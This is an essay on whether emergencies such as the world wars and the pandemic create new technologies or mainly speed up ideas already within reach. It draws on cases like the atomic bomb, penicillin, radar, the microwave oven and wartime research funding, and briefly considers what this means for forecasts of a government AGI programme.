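# Whether Crises Invent New Technologies or Only Deploy Ones Already Within Reach

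## The question and what counts as inventing a technology

Radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb came into use during the Second World War, and new vaccines came into use during the Covid-19 pandemic. Historians, economists and science administrators disagree about whether these emergencies produced new ideas or mainly sped up the engineering and production of ideas that scientists already had. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes a crisis as a problem that is urgent, high-stakes and often unanticipated. Because losses mount quickly, speed becomes the main aim of research, ahead of cost.

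The atomic bomb shows that the dispute is hard to settle because people can agree on the dates and still disagree about what counts as an invention. Chemists in Germany found the first clear evidence of nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus in two, in December 1938, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*. War broke out in Europe about nine months later. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* records that scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory exploded a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. People who think of an invention as an idea can argue that the war only led to the bomb's construction, since fission was discovered in peacetime. But nobody had even a reactor in 1939, so those who think an invention must be a working device can argue that the bomb was invented during the war.

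### Discovery, invention, development and scale-up

Much of the disagreement goes away once the stages have separate names.

- Discovery is finding a fact or principle of nature that nobody knew before.
- Invention is making a first working device, substance or method, whether or not it rests on a new discovery.
- Development is turning that first version into something reliable enough to use.
- Scale-up is producing and distributing the developed technology in the quantities people need.

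The microwave oven went through all four, starting during a war. Raytheon, a Massachusetts company, made magnetrons, the tubes that generate microwaves, for military radar. According to MIT Technology Review's *Melted Chocolate to Microwave* (1999), the company credits its engineer Percy Spencer with discovering microwave cooking in 1945. A strict reader might call this a new use for a known kind of heating rather than a new fact of nature, and the distinction is often blurry. *October 8, 1945* (2015), an APS News column on the history of physics, dates the first patent to that day, eight weeks after Japan's surrender.

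The microwave oven developed slowly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A History of the Microwave Oven*, the prototype tested in a Boston restaurant stood almost two metres tall and weighed about 340 kilograms. Raytheon offered a home model in 1955 for $1,295, but few people bought it. The Japanese firm Sharp began mass production in 1962, and a $495 countertop model went on sale in the United States in 1967. Until then, the buyers were mainly restaurants (Library of Congress, 2021).

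The war produced the observation that led to the microwave oven, and the tube that made that observation possible. The patent came just after the fighting ended, and the kitchen appliance came two decades later, in peacetime.

Other writers define invention differently, and the definition can decide whether crises count as inventing anything. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, a guide to the research literature, uses "invention" for the first occurrence of an idea for a product or process and "innovation" for its first commercialisation, which can come several decades later. His example is Leonardo da Vinci, who had advanced ideas for an aircraft but lacked the materials, the production skills and above all an engine. If the first idea counts as the invention, Leonardo has a fair claim to the aeroplane, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who envisaged a possible nuclear bomb in 1934, has a fair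 claim to the bomb four years before anyone had recognised fission. Crises would then hardly ever invent anything, since somebody can nearly always be found who had the idea earlier, whereas counting only the mass-produced version would credit crises with a great many inventions.

Fagerberg also quotes the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who thought it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. Later improvements may matter far more economically than the first version. For example, the countertop microwave oven changed how households cook, while a 340-kilogram model that worked on the same principle did not. This is a reason not to discount a war's contribution because it "merely" developed something.

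The distinction between basic and applied research also causes trouble. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide to collecting statistics on research, defines both as work undertaken to acquire new knowledge. They differ in purpose, since applied research has a specific practical aim and basic research has no particular application in view. A physicist who measures how readily a nucleus splits is doing basic research if she is just curious and applied research if the result is meant for designing a bomb, though the measurement may be the same. We therefore can't tell whether a wartime agency's scientists discovered anything just from knowing that it paid for applied research. The manual also warns against treating the categories as a sequence, since development work can feed back into basic research.

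### What it means for a technology to be within reach

A technology is within reach if, at the start of the crisis, specialists could already say what had to be done, and the work, however enormous, did not depend on any undiscovered principle.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines a problem's "surface area" as how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs by a few people, and hiring thousands more does little. More funding speeds up progress when the surface area is large. The paper uses "runway" for the stage at which a massively funded engineering effort could finish the job.

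Levin and Maas illustrate this with a thought experiment. At its peak, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, took about 0.4% of US GDP. Suppose the government had spent a hundred times that share, 40%, on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932. They think it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem into tasks such as separating isotopes or shaping explosive charges, so nobody would have known where to spend the money. This counterfactual is open to some doubt. Enrico Fermi's group in Italy produced fission in 1934 without recognising it, and a richer programme might have caught the mistake, but it would then have had only about a year to do the rest of the work.

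What stands between a crisis and its solution can be any of three quite different things.

The principle behind a technology may be known before anyone knows how to make it work at scale. By the autumn of 1941 American scientists knew broadly how a bomb might work, and the main obstacle was producing enough fissile material. They had five possible methods and could not tell which would work at scale, so the government paid for all five. By early 1943 two had failed. Most of what people call engineering under pressure is work of this kind, which can cost huge sums without requiring a new idea about nature.

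In directed search, the answer is unknown but the procedure for finding it is familiar. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that the wartime American malaria programme supported research or testing of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. Nobody knew beforehand which compound would be best, or whether any would beat the drug already in use, but the chemists knew how to make the next candidate and the doctors knew how to test it.

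The hardest case is a missing principle. More effort on existing approaches does not reach the goal, because nobody has thought of or observed what would make them work. Nuclear weapons were in this position in 1932. A conceptual breakthrough is a new principle or method that closes such a gap, and whether crises can bring about these breakthroughs is the most contested part of the dispute.

Sorting problems this way is easier afterwards than at the time. Wartime research leaders expected that making penicillin synthetically would be cheaper and more feasible than growing it in mould, and some scientists promised results in months. They failed during the war. Synthesis had looked like a matter of working out details but proved surprisingly complex, and the troops' penicillin came from mould, the method several officials had doubted. Gross and Sampat suggest that anyone organising a crisis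 effort should first ask whether the main obstacle is research or production. That is sensible advice, though the penicillin case shows that capable people can misjudge how hard the research will be.

### Dating the ideas

We can test whether a crisis invented a technology by dating each essential idea behind it and comparing those dates with the start of the crisis. If every idea came earlier, the crisis contributed development and scale-up. If people working on the emergency came up with one or more of the ideas after it began, that supports the claim that the crisis produced something new.

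Anyone applying the test needs to state two choices. The first is the crisis's start date. Scientists at Berkeley discovered plutonium in January and February 1941, well after the war began in Europe but ten months before the United States entered it, so the discovery falls inside the crisis or before it depending on whose crisis one means. The second is how finely to divide the ideas. "Nuclear fission" is a single early entry, but if it is split into each thing physicists had to learn before they could design a weapon, some of the entries fall in the 1940s.

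The test's main weakness is hindsight. Whoever draws up the list knows what worked, so it contains only the ideas that mattered, in an order that makes each step look obvious. Physicists at the time had no such list. After Fermi's group missed fission in 1934, Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann spent 1935 to 1937 studying the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons, and assumed these were elements slightly heavier than uranium. By the summer of 1939, fission was public and two teams had shown that it releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. By this test, the bomb was then nearly within reach, but most scientists still doubted that a highly explosive chain reaction was possible.

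A partial remedy is to check each entry against what specialists said when the technology was new, and to look at projects that seemed equally promising but failed, such as synthetic penicillin.

The test also leaves out how long the technology would have taken without the crisis (the counterfactual delay). All the ideas can be in place and still go unused for thirty years because nobody will pay for the next step. Gross and Sampat acknowledge a similar problem in their own work. Without a counterfactual, they cannot be certain which features of the American war effort were essential, and much of the testimony comes from people who ran it and may lack perspective.

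### The wartime research office and the three positions

Much of the evidence comes from one US agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee on 27 June 1940 to put civilian scientists to work on military technology. On 28 June 1941 he set up the larger OSRD under Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at MIT. OSRD absorbed the committee and added a branch for medical research. Its mandate was applied research on the instruments of warfare and on medical problems that affected national defence. By the end it had spent about $536 million on research and development through more than 2,500 contracts, mainly with universities and companies. OSRD set its priorities by military need and mostly took basic science as given. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD administrator,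 later wrote that "time set a limit on what could be done". The exception was fission, which was so new that the committee first had to pay several universities to deepen the basic science.

People who study this record and others like it take roughly three positions. The first is that crises draw on existing knowledge and add money, coordination and speed. The second is that crises create technologies that would otherwise have come much later, or perhaps not at all. The third is that crises mainly divert research from other subjects or hold it back. These positions can overlap. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) stress how much the war effort owed to earlier basic science, but they also cite the view of OSRD's executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, that some research subjects were "born of war", and they note that the war interrupted work in other areas.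 The disagreement is over which effect is largest, and for which kinds of technology.

The answer matters for forecasts of AI because governments might one day treat advanced AI as an emergency and fund it accordingly. Levin and Maas ask what would happen if a state ran a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least at human level in every cognitive domain. Such a programme could bring AGI many years closer if the essential ideas already exist, but if a principle is missing, even a very large budget might change little until someone finds it. Levin and Maas also allow that one last theoretical insight could make existing machines and methods sufficient, leaving no period in which spending on that scale would help much. In 2020, they thought that more basic research most likely had to come first. A forecaster who believes that crises can supply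 missing principles will expect a government programme to bring AGI sooner even if basic research is still needed, but one who believes that crises only deploy what is within reach must first work out whether a principle is still missing.

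## The case that crises draw on knowledge already in hand

In October 1945, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told a Senate committee that what had happened during the war was not science. TIME quoted him as saying that the spirit of the work was "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known", which he contrasted with the "sober, modest attempt to penetrate the unknown".

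A month later Oppenheimer (1945), in *Address to the American Philosophical Society*, said that there had been "little fundamental discovery" at Los Alamos and that the bomb was "not a new conception". He also said that they "had many surprises" and that his staff had learned a good deal about atomic nuclei and how matter behaves under extreme conditions. In a later passage in TIME's *Science Expiation*, he wrote that the decisive physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals".

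Oppenheimer was asking whether people at Los Alamos had gained a great new insight into the physical world, and most inventions in history would fail that test. He wasn't denying that they had found things out.

### Why administrators stayed with what they knew

James Conant of OSRD argued in 1947 that the time for basic research is before a crisis, as Gross and Sampat report. Once the war came, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". He thought the main problem in mobilising science was to connect the laboratory, the pilot plant and the factory with each other and with the battlefront.

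The timing supports him. His colleague Irvin Stewart wrote that it would normally take several years to get from an idea to a finished product used in battle. The United States fought for less than four years, so at that pace an idea from 1943 would have reached the troops after the war was over.

OSRD's procedures favoured work that could start at once. In the summer of 1940 its founders surveyed universities to find out what staff, facilities and research they already had. They preferred contractors who needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. Most contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and OSRD extended them if the work was going well. Researchers could choose their own methods, but the objective was normally military. OSRD therefore had little use for speculative ideas that might take fifteen years to produce results.

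A. N. Richards, who chaired OSRD's medical research committee, said much the same about medicine in the U.S. Senate's *Hearings on Science Legislation* (1945). He called the committee's research "developmental" rather than basic, and his first example was penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it because his cultures were accidentally contaminated and he digressed from his main research to study the contaminant. Richards thought it "highly questionable" whether Fleming would have made the discovery under the restrictions of a wartime government contract.

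This is a good argument about chance discoveries, since someone has to be free to follow them up. But accidents also happen in wartime laboratories and factories, and a contract that doesn't specify the method gives people some freedom to pursue them. The discovery of microwave cooking at Raytheon is one example.

Gross and Sampat reach a similar general view from OSRD's contracts and from case studies of radar, atomic fission, penicillin and malaria drugs. They contrast the agency's applied work with that of the peacetime agencies that followed, where scientists propose most projects and much of the research is fundamental.

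### The First World War and the oil shocks

In *The Invention of the War Machine*, an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, Mills and Mills (2014) argue that most of the famous technologies of the First World War were peacetime ones that armies adapted. Submarines were at least half a century old, machine guns had existed for decades, and Henry Shrapnel had developed his shell in the 1780s. The Allies searched for German submarines with hydrophones, underwater listening devices that sailors had first used for navigation and then, after the Titanic sank in 1912, for locating icebergs. Germany made explosives with the help of the Haber-Bosch process for synthesising ammonia, which industry had developed several years before the war.

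The pattern was similar in much of medicine. About a dozen years before the war, doctors had learned that people have different blood types, which explained why some transfusions killed the patient. During the war they used that knowledge widely for the first time, giving transfusions to tens of thousands of wounded men.

Perhaps the essay's most useful example is a failure. In March 1918, a pilotless aircraft flew and landed successfully as part of a US Navy project. The Navy dropped the project a few years later because other technologies it depended on did not yet exist. This is what we should expect if urgency can't make up for missing knowledge, but the war ended eight months after the flight, so the project had also lost its urgency.

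Mills and Mills allow some exceptions. They consider the tank, the fragmentation hand grenade and chemical weapons better candidates for real wartime inventions. They also think a larger share of innovations in medicine came directly from the war. Surgeons pioneered modern plastic surgery because of shell injuries. They also began splinting broken thighbones, and the death rate from that injury fell from about 80% to 20%.

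It isn't clear how the essay separates new technologies from existing ones. The tank combined high-strength steel with the internal combustion engine, both of which already existed, and the British grenade improved on a Belgian officer's design. If a peacetime ancestor is enough to disqualify a technology as new, the tank should be disqualified too. The examples are also a selection of famous cases, so "most" is Mills and Mills's judgement rather than a count.

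Mills and Mills also complicate Richards's penicillin example. They link Fleming's discovery to the First World War because he said his experience in battlefield hospitals contributed to his later research. The link is loose, but it suggests that some of the knowledge available at the start of one crisis may come from an earlier one.

Matt Clancy gives the most balanced version of this position in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*. Clancy, who writes *New Things Under the Sun*, a running review of academic research on innovation, proposes that invention needs both necessity and knowledge. He has no doubt that need drives inventive effort, but he writes that "You cannot will technologies into being". If you could, he argues, the world would not have waited so long for atomic bombs and mRNA vaccines.

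The oil shocks of the 1970s are his most interesting case because the need did not bring a quick solution. When oil prices jumped, researchers began working on energy efficiency and alternatives to oil, but much of the benefit came well after prices had fallen. Renewable energy took decades to displace a significant share of fossil fuels.

I would not put too much weight on this, partly because cheap oil removed much of the motive for switching, and power stations stay in use for a long time even when something better exists.

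 Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that knowledge was missing.

Clancy also quotes Gross and Sampat for the claim that the time for basic research is before a crisis. In that sentence they are reporting what Conant thought, so Clancy, Gross and Sampat, and Conant count as a single source for this claim.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. In a crisis, a technology is worth most if it arrives before the crisis ends.
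2. Getting from a new principle to a product that people can use normally takes longer than the crisis lasts.
3. Managers can plan development work, but they can't plan when somebody will discover a missing principle.
4. Sensible managers therefore put their people and money into problems that specialists already know how to attack.
5. So the technologies that come out of a crisis rest on principles that scientists knew before it began.

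The claim that crises draw on knowledge already in hand is plausible only if it refers to the principles of the underlying science. It would be plainly false if it covered every fact the researchers used. Richards told the senators that the military's medical questions had revealed gaps in knowledge that only research could fill, and that the government set up his committee to fill them.

The weakest step in the argument concerns how long a new principle takes to become a product, because a crash programme (a publicly driven effort that accepts waste in order to finish sooner) is meant to shorten that interval. Plutonium, for example, went from discovery to a working bomb in about four and a half years. It is debatable whether a new element counts as a new principle, but the normal interval is clearly not fixed, and an emergency that lasted fifteen years would leave much more room for new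 science than the Second World War did.

The conclusion also doesn't strictly follow from what managers choose to fund, because people working on a well-understood problem sometimes find something nobody was looking for.

### Is "already in hand" only hindsight?

One objection is that nobody can know in advance that existing knowledge will be enough. Richards recalled that at a meeting in October 1941, officials asked four companies whether they could produce penicillin, and only one company's representative was enthusiastic. He told the U.S. Senate that "it was all a gamble".

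Defenders can reply that the companies were gambling on whether they could make enough penicillin, not on anyone discovering a new law of chemistry. They already knew what to try. This reply seems right to me for penicillin.

The atomic bomb is harder to explain this way. *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Leviero's newspaper report from December 1945, describes Leo Szilard's testimony to the Senate. Szilard said that scientists in the United States should have realised by the autumn of 1940 that they might be able to produce enough light uranium, the kind a bomb needs. They did not realise it until British scientists passed on their own conclusions in mid-1941. He blamed secrecy rules that kept American researchers from putting "2 and 2" together.

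According to Szilard, the necessary facts were known, but nobody in the United States had put them together. British scientists did so during the war. Those who hold that crises draw on existing knowledge may call this step a deduction from known facts rather than a discovery, but many important scientific ideas are deductions of that kind.

A bigger problem with using OSRD's record as evidence is that its committees screened proposals for scientific feasibility and, with few exceptions, chose not to fund basic research. It is therefore unsurprising that the agency made few basic discoveries. Its record shows that capable administrators thought basic research wasn't worth the risk in wartime, but not what would have happened if they had funded more of it.

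### Did the claim serve the people who made it?

The other objection is about motive. When Richards testified, the Senate was considering bills on how the government should support science in peacetime. If wars use up basic knowledge without replacing it, the government has a good reason to pay for more of it between wars. Conant ran a university, and Bush, besides heading OSRD, ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. Institutions like theirs stood to gain from such funding. Richards openly offered his examples as a preface to the argument that a national research foundation should work differently from his wartime committee.

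These men's motive doesn't make their claim false, and they also had a motive to say the opposite. They had run the wartime effort and could have claimed great discoveries for it. Instead, Richards warned the senators that, however valuable the penicillin research was, they should not misunderstand its nature "as an intellectual effort".

People with other aims said similar things. Oppenheimer did so while arguing that the tight control in the administration's atomic energy bill should not become the pattern for the future. Alan Valentine, president of the University of Rochester, was attacking restrictions on research in Germany and Japan when he said that leading war scientists admitted to using up the "capital" of prewar fundamental research. These witnesses aren't fully independent, since all of them wanted to protect basic science in some way.

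The motives of the men asking for money in 1945 do not change the dates of the discoveries. Fleming's, for example, came before the war. Self-interest is more likely to have affected how these men ranked the work, with prewar discovery as the real achievement and everything after it as mere application.

### What would refute the position

The strict version holds that crises never supply a missing principle, and one clear case would refute it. The technology would have to be out of reach when the crisis began, become possible because someone working on the emergency found the missing principle, and come into use before the emergency ended. Microwave cooking doesn't qualify, because the ovens came after the war.

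Most people who hold the view would probably defend the milder claim that crises *mostly* draw on existing knowledge. Refuting that claim would require counting cases. A historian could list the problems a crisis agency took on, including the ones it failed to solve, and record which had no known scientific principle to work from at the outset. If the agency solved those problems about as often as the others, what scientists knew beforehand mattered much less than Conant and Clancy think.

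Evidence that a technology would have arrived decades later without the crisis would not refute either version. Richards told the senators that American work on developing penicillin would not have happened without the resources the war made available. He rightly saw no conflict between this and his claim that the work was developmental.

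## The case that crises create technologies that would otherwise come much later

Sampat (2022) recounts in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* that in the summer of 1941 the United States did not have enough penicillin to treat a single patient. Fleming had discovered the drug in 1928, and researchers at Oxford had purified it by 1939.

People who think crises create technologies point to the gap between a discovery and a usable product. An idea in a journal or a small sample in a laboratory doesn't cure anyone. Somebody has to pay for years of work that might fail, persuade laboratories and factories to work together, and buy the first version while it is still expensive and unreliable. In peacetime, decades may pass before anyone is willing to do this, while a government in a crisis may do all of it at once.

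This argument is consistent with everything Conant and Oppenheimer said about prewar science. If scientists knew a principle in 1930 but no company would have built the device before 1970, building it in 1945 because of a war gives people 25 more years to use it.

### Ruttan's six technologies

The economist Vernon Ruttan reluctantly came to make an ambitious version of this case. He had shared the historian John Nef's view that wartime technology draws on earlier advances in knowledge. He had also written a long book on technology and growth without paying particular attention to the military's role, though the issue was "sitting there in plain sight".

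In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) examines six general-purpose technologies (those that affect many industries): interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the Internet, and the space industries. He argues that without military and defence-related research and purchasing, the commercial development of each would have come substantially later. He doubts that anyone would have developed nuclear power at all.

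The purchasing matters at least as much as the research. Early versions of a technology usually cost too much for ordinary customers, but the cost falls as manufacturers gain experience. An army that cares more about performance than price will buy the early versions, giving manufacturers that experience. In a lecture with the same title, Ruttan (2006) reports that the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, by 1953, and that defence and related buyers still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960.

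The Boeing 707 is perhaps a more persuasive example, because Boeing roughly knew what it wanted to build but lacked a customer. Its engineers began considering a jet airliner in the late 1940s, but early sales seemed unlikely to cover the cost of development. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem. The military contributed less directly to the 747. Boeing lost a 1965 competition to design a large military transport, then used its design as the starting point for the airliner.

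Ruttan finds it very hard to imagine the US government spending so much on nuclear research without the threat of a German bomb. He cites Chauncey Starr, an experienced observer of the industry, who thought that without the threat of war, fission would have remained a mostly academic subject, with low-power reactors making isotopes for medicine and industry. The first American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a design adapted from submarine reactors.

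The military played different parts in the other cases. Federal armouries developed guns with interchangeable parts in the early nineteenth century, and their methods spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually Ford's cars. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the computer network that became the Internet. The US Army brought over the German rocket team on whose work the early American space programme was based.

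Ruttan thinks private firms would not have filled the gap because their managers rarely have capital they can commit for ten or twenty years before seeing a return. The benefits of a radically new technology also spread so widely that the firm paying for it captures only a small part. He calls the military technologies "inordinately expensive" and doesn't claim that military spending is an efficient way to get civilian technology.

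### How long the wait would have been

For most of his cases, Ruttan says only that the delay without the crisis would have been substantial, and doesn't estimate its length. But in an appendix he imagines a history of computers, microprocessors and the Internet in which the Second World War and the Cold War either never happened or had no effect on commercial technology.

He keeps the first electronic digital computer in 1940 and the transistor in 1947, their actual dates, but delays four later technologies by 8 to 23 years. The first commercial computer moves from 1952 to 1960, and the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, moves from 1958 to 1968. The machine that routes messages around a computer network moves from 1969 to 1992, and the web browser moves from 1990 to 2002.

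Ruttan admits that the timing is "clearly subjective", and the length of the delay for "the Internet" depends heavily on which milestone is used. In his imagined world, the routing machine arrives 23 years late but the browser only 12, so the gap between them is ten years instead of the actual 21. The shorter gap isn't absurd, since other technologies would have had time to catch up.

The length of a delay is hard to estimate from one history because it depends on the chance that somebody would have funded the next step in any given peacetime year. A 5% chance would mean an average wait of 20 years, while a 20% chance would mean five. Historians can't observe this chance, because the war ended the wait before anyone could see how long it would last.

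The answer also depends on which events one imagines never happened. Ruttan removes the effects of both the world war and the Cold War, so he estimates the effect of some fifty years of military demand, which is much larger than that of a single emergency. Delays can spread from one technology to another. Ruttan suggests that if propeller airliners had matured later, developing jets would have seemed less urgent.

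Brauer (2007) complains in *Review article* that Ruttan traces how each technology developed but never seriously asks what people might have built instead. Zeppelin's airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914, and Brauer suggests that we might fly in airships today if they had not been such easy targets in wartime. Airships are a rather far-fetched alternative to the jet airliner, but he is right that the 707 was not the only possible outcome.

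Nuclear power is a better example. The US Atomic Energy Commission was still comparing reactor designs when it had to choose one, because the Navy had chosen the light-water reactor for its submarines and President Eisenhower wanted to show the world a nuclear power programme quickly. Ruttan thinks it quite possible that the United States would have been better placed to use nuclear power in the twenty-first century if it had moved more slowly in the 1950s and 1960s. Military demand may have led to the first reactors being built sooner but delayed better ones.

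The most useful evidence on how long a technology would have been delayed without a crisis comes from rivals developing the same invention. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both began developing jet engines in the 1930s with their own resources and no military contract. If two people started this way, a third would probably have followed before long, so the jet engine might not have come much later without a crisis. The jet airliner might have been delayed longer, because military demand drove most public funding for jet development by the late 1930s.

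Brauer makes a similar comparison for satellites. A US Army rocket based on missile technology launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958. The Vanguard rocket, which descended from rockets for studying the weather, launched another on 17 March. Without the missile, the first American satellite would have come about six weeks later. But a naval laboratory ran Vanguard, and both launches came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The comparison shows that the Army's missile wasn't essential, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without the Cold War.

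Brauer also doubts Ruttan's estimate, made elsewhere, that the Internet would otherwise have been delayed by "at least another decade." In 1960, two years before ARPA hired him to run its computing office, Joseph Licklider had published his ideas about people and computers working together. Brauer finds it inconceivable that he would not have pursued them elsewhere. That may be true, but Licklider would still have needed someone to pay for a national network. Brauer suggests the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that took over some of the work in the 1980s. It could have done so earlier if Congress had given it the money, but Ruttan doubts that Congress would have.

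### Shortages that tell inventors where to look

A crisis can also change what people invent, without decades of spending. In 1969 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg discussed how shortages and other constraints, often caused by war, can influence the direction of technical change. Sampat notes that Rosenberg quoted Karl Marx, who claimed that after every important strike "there appeared a new machine".

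A manufacturer always wants to cut costs, the argument goes, which gives him a reason to invent something but no way to choose which of a hundred costs to attack first. When a strike takes away his workers or a blockade cuts off a raw material, everybody in the firm can see which part of the process is the bottleneck, and they all work on it at once.

During the First World War, the Allies cut off Germany's supply of the malaria drug quinine. German chemists later searched for substitutes, perhaps with that shortage in mind, and one result was the synthetic drug atabrine.

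The US Navy did something similar on purpose when it asked Edwin Cohn, a Harvard chemist, to find a substitute for blood. Cohn had been studying protein chemistry with little interest in its medical uses. He first tried cow's blood, which didn't work in humans, and then isolated albumin, a protein, from human blood. Doctors used it on casualties after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. After the war, Sampat reports, researchers used the techniques to isolate other blood proteins and treat conditions from measles to clotting problems. Cohn already had most of the skills he needed, but he might never have worked on the problem if the Navy hadn't asked him to.

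Rosenberg raised the awkward question of whether this argument amounts to saying that "constraints are good for you". If the invention was worth having, why hadn't anyone made it already? Perhaps it wasn't worth having until the shortage, in which case the crisis only made people solve a problem that it caused. Or perhaps people overlook opportunities until something forces them to look. Cohn's case fits the second explanation better, since hospitals needed blood products in peacetime too.

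Sampat cites Irvin Stewart of OSRD, who thought that people cooperated and shared information partly because they knew the war was temporary. They might not have kept it up indefinitely, so a peacetime government might not get the same results by copying the wartime arrangements.

This mechanism supports a weaker claim than Ruttan's. Clancy's point that need can't produce a technology without the necessary knowledge also applies to shortages, and the people who work on solving a shortage have usually stopped working on something else.

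### What happened to invention after the war

Sampat describes an early version of *America, Jump-Started*, his paper with Daniel Gross, which measures the longer-run effects. Sampat and Gross linked the records of 2,254 OSRD contracts to American patents from 1920 to 1979. For each field of technology, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD contracts.

They then compared fields with high and low shares, before and after the war, and compared American with foreign inventors who patented in the United States. If a field was about to boom anyway because of scientific progress, foreign inventors should have patented more in it too. A gain that appears only among Americans, and mainly in the fields where OSRD was active, is more likely to have been caused by OSRD.

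American patenting in the quarter of fields with the highest OSRD shares was 50 to 60% higher, relative to the lowest quarter, and the effect lasted for decades. The effect was weaker in fields with lower shares, as one would expect if OSRD was the cause. Comparisons with the British and French patent offices gave similar results. The study also found effects, lasting into the 1970s, on where in the United States people invented things.

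This is much better evidence than a narrative about one technology, though the foreign comparison is imperfect. War damage that hurt foreign inventors equally in every field wouldn't bias the estimate, but postwar restrictions on German and Japanese research would inflate it if they fell hardest on the fields OSRD had worked in.

Patents are a poor guide to OSRD's medical research, because its medical committee produced nearly 2,500 publications and only 81 patents. Sampat therefore turns to case studies, including one on cortisone. Before the war, drug companies and universities were extracting hormones from animals' adrenal glands. Rumours then spread that British and German pilots were taking these hormones to fight fatigue and cope with altitude. The committee paid for tests on aviators and for chemists to make the hormones synthetically.

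The hormones turned out not to help much in flight, but the committee kept paying for the synthesis, a decision that the historian Nicolas Rasmussen called "curious". Shortly after the war, doctors tested one of the compounds, cortisone, on arthritis and other diseases, and it became famous as a miracle drug. So the war helped produce an important medicine for a reason that proved mostly wrong. It is unclear how much sooner cortisone came because of the war, since companies had been investing heavily in hormones throughout the 1930s.

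Vaccines show what limits these effects. Kendall Hoyt, a historian of vaccine development whom Sampat cites, counts 28 diseases that twentieth-century researchers identified as preventable by vaccination, and credits the wartime effort with contributing to new or better vaccines against 10 of them. A lack of prewar basic research held back the work on anthrax. The wartime vaccine against pneumococcus, a cause of pneumonia, worked, but antibiotics may have shrunk the market for it after the war. Sampat suggests that for a crisis effort to have lasting effects, it may need continuing demand afterwards as well as the existing knowledge Conant stressed.

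### Was it the crisis, or decades of military buying?

Much of Ruttan's evidence comes from work that was longer and less urgent than a response to a crisis. Ruttan credits the military with patience, which governments lack in an emergency. ARPA set up its computing office in 1962, and the military gave up its last responsibility for the Internet in 1990. This 28-year programme had little in common with OSRD's six-month contracts.

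He could reply that the patience depended on fear. In his view, it took a major war or the threat of one to make American politicians spend on this scale, and particular scares set off new programmes, as when Sputnik led to the creation of NASA. This is a reasonable defence of the book, whose title is about war rather than crises, but it is much weaker evidence about a three-year pandemic.

Ruttan also describes an exception, the biotechnology industry. For more than three decades from the late 1930s, private foundations and government science agencies paid for most of the molecular biology research that led to it. Companies entered the field only in the 1970s. The long-term support came mostly from outside the military, so a war isn't always necessary to get it.

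Another objection to the patent study is that more patents after a war don't show that anyone found a new principle during it, since inventors can take out thousands of patents on refinements. People who hold this position can reply that their claim is about inventions and when they arrive, and that patents are reasonable evidence of inventions. The objection therefore only works against the claim that the war produced new science.

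The military kept buying in many of the same fields after 1945, and this objection is harder to answer. Sampat suggests that continuing military and civilian demand may help explain why the effects lasted. If so, the 50 to 60% combines the effect of OSRD with the later effect of the Cold War. The estimate also comes from comparing fields, so some of the gain may come from inventors who would otherwise have worked in other fields.

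## The case that crises mainly divert research or hold it back

A count of the patents that followed a war effort leaves out the work its scientists would otherwise have done. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) notes that Fritz Haber's German poison gas unit in the First World War included seven scientists who won Nobel Prizes. One was Otto Hahn, who later helped find the evidence for fission. The American unit recruited the young James Conant.

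People who hold the third position think crises move researchers like these from open questions to urgent ones. The benefits, such as radar, are easy to see, but nobody can know what Hahn might have discovered in 1916 if the war hadn't diverted him.

### What the scientists would have done otherwise

The economist John Quiggin made this argument in 2015 on the group blog Crooked Timber. He agrees with Conant that the Second World War mainly applied earlier research, as with penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft. But he argues that war favours development at the expense of research, because the resources used this way would otherwise have gone, in large part, to "research of the kind that made these developments possible".

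Conant and Quiggin can therefore agree that a crisis produces little new basic science and still disagree about whether the net effect is a gain. Suppose a war brings one technology forward by ten years and delays five others by three years each. If all six are equally valuable, the world gains ten years of use and loses fifteen. But if the first is penicillin and the others are minor, the result is a net gain. Nobody has the figures to make this calculation for a real war.

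Some of the losses were permanent. Henry Moseley, one of the best experimental physicists of his generation, was killed at Gallipoli in 1915, and the theoretical physicist Karl Schwarzschild died the next year. According to Quiggin, half of the 1914 class at the École Normale Supérieure, an elite French college, died. In the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed the German engineer Konrad Zuse's early computers, and he did not resume the work for years.

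Several of Quiggin's readers objected that most of the money would never have gone to research. One pointed out that the B-29 bomber programme used far more money and people than basic research ever had, and argued that most of these resources came from household consumption and postponed investment. Another thought societies always spend too little on science, so a war brings them closer to the right amount.

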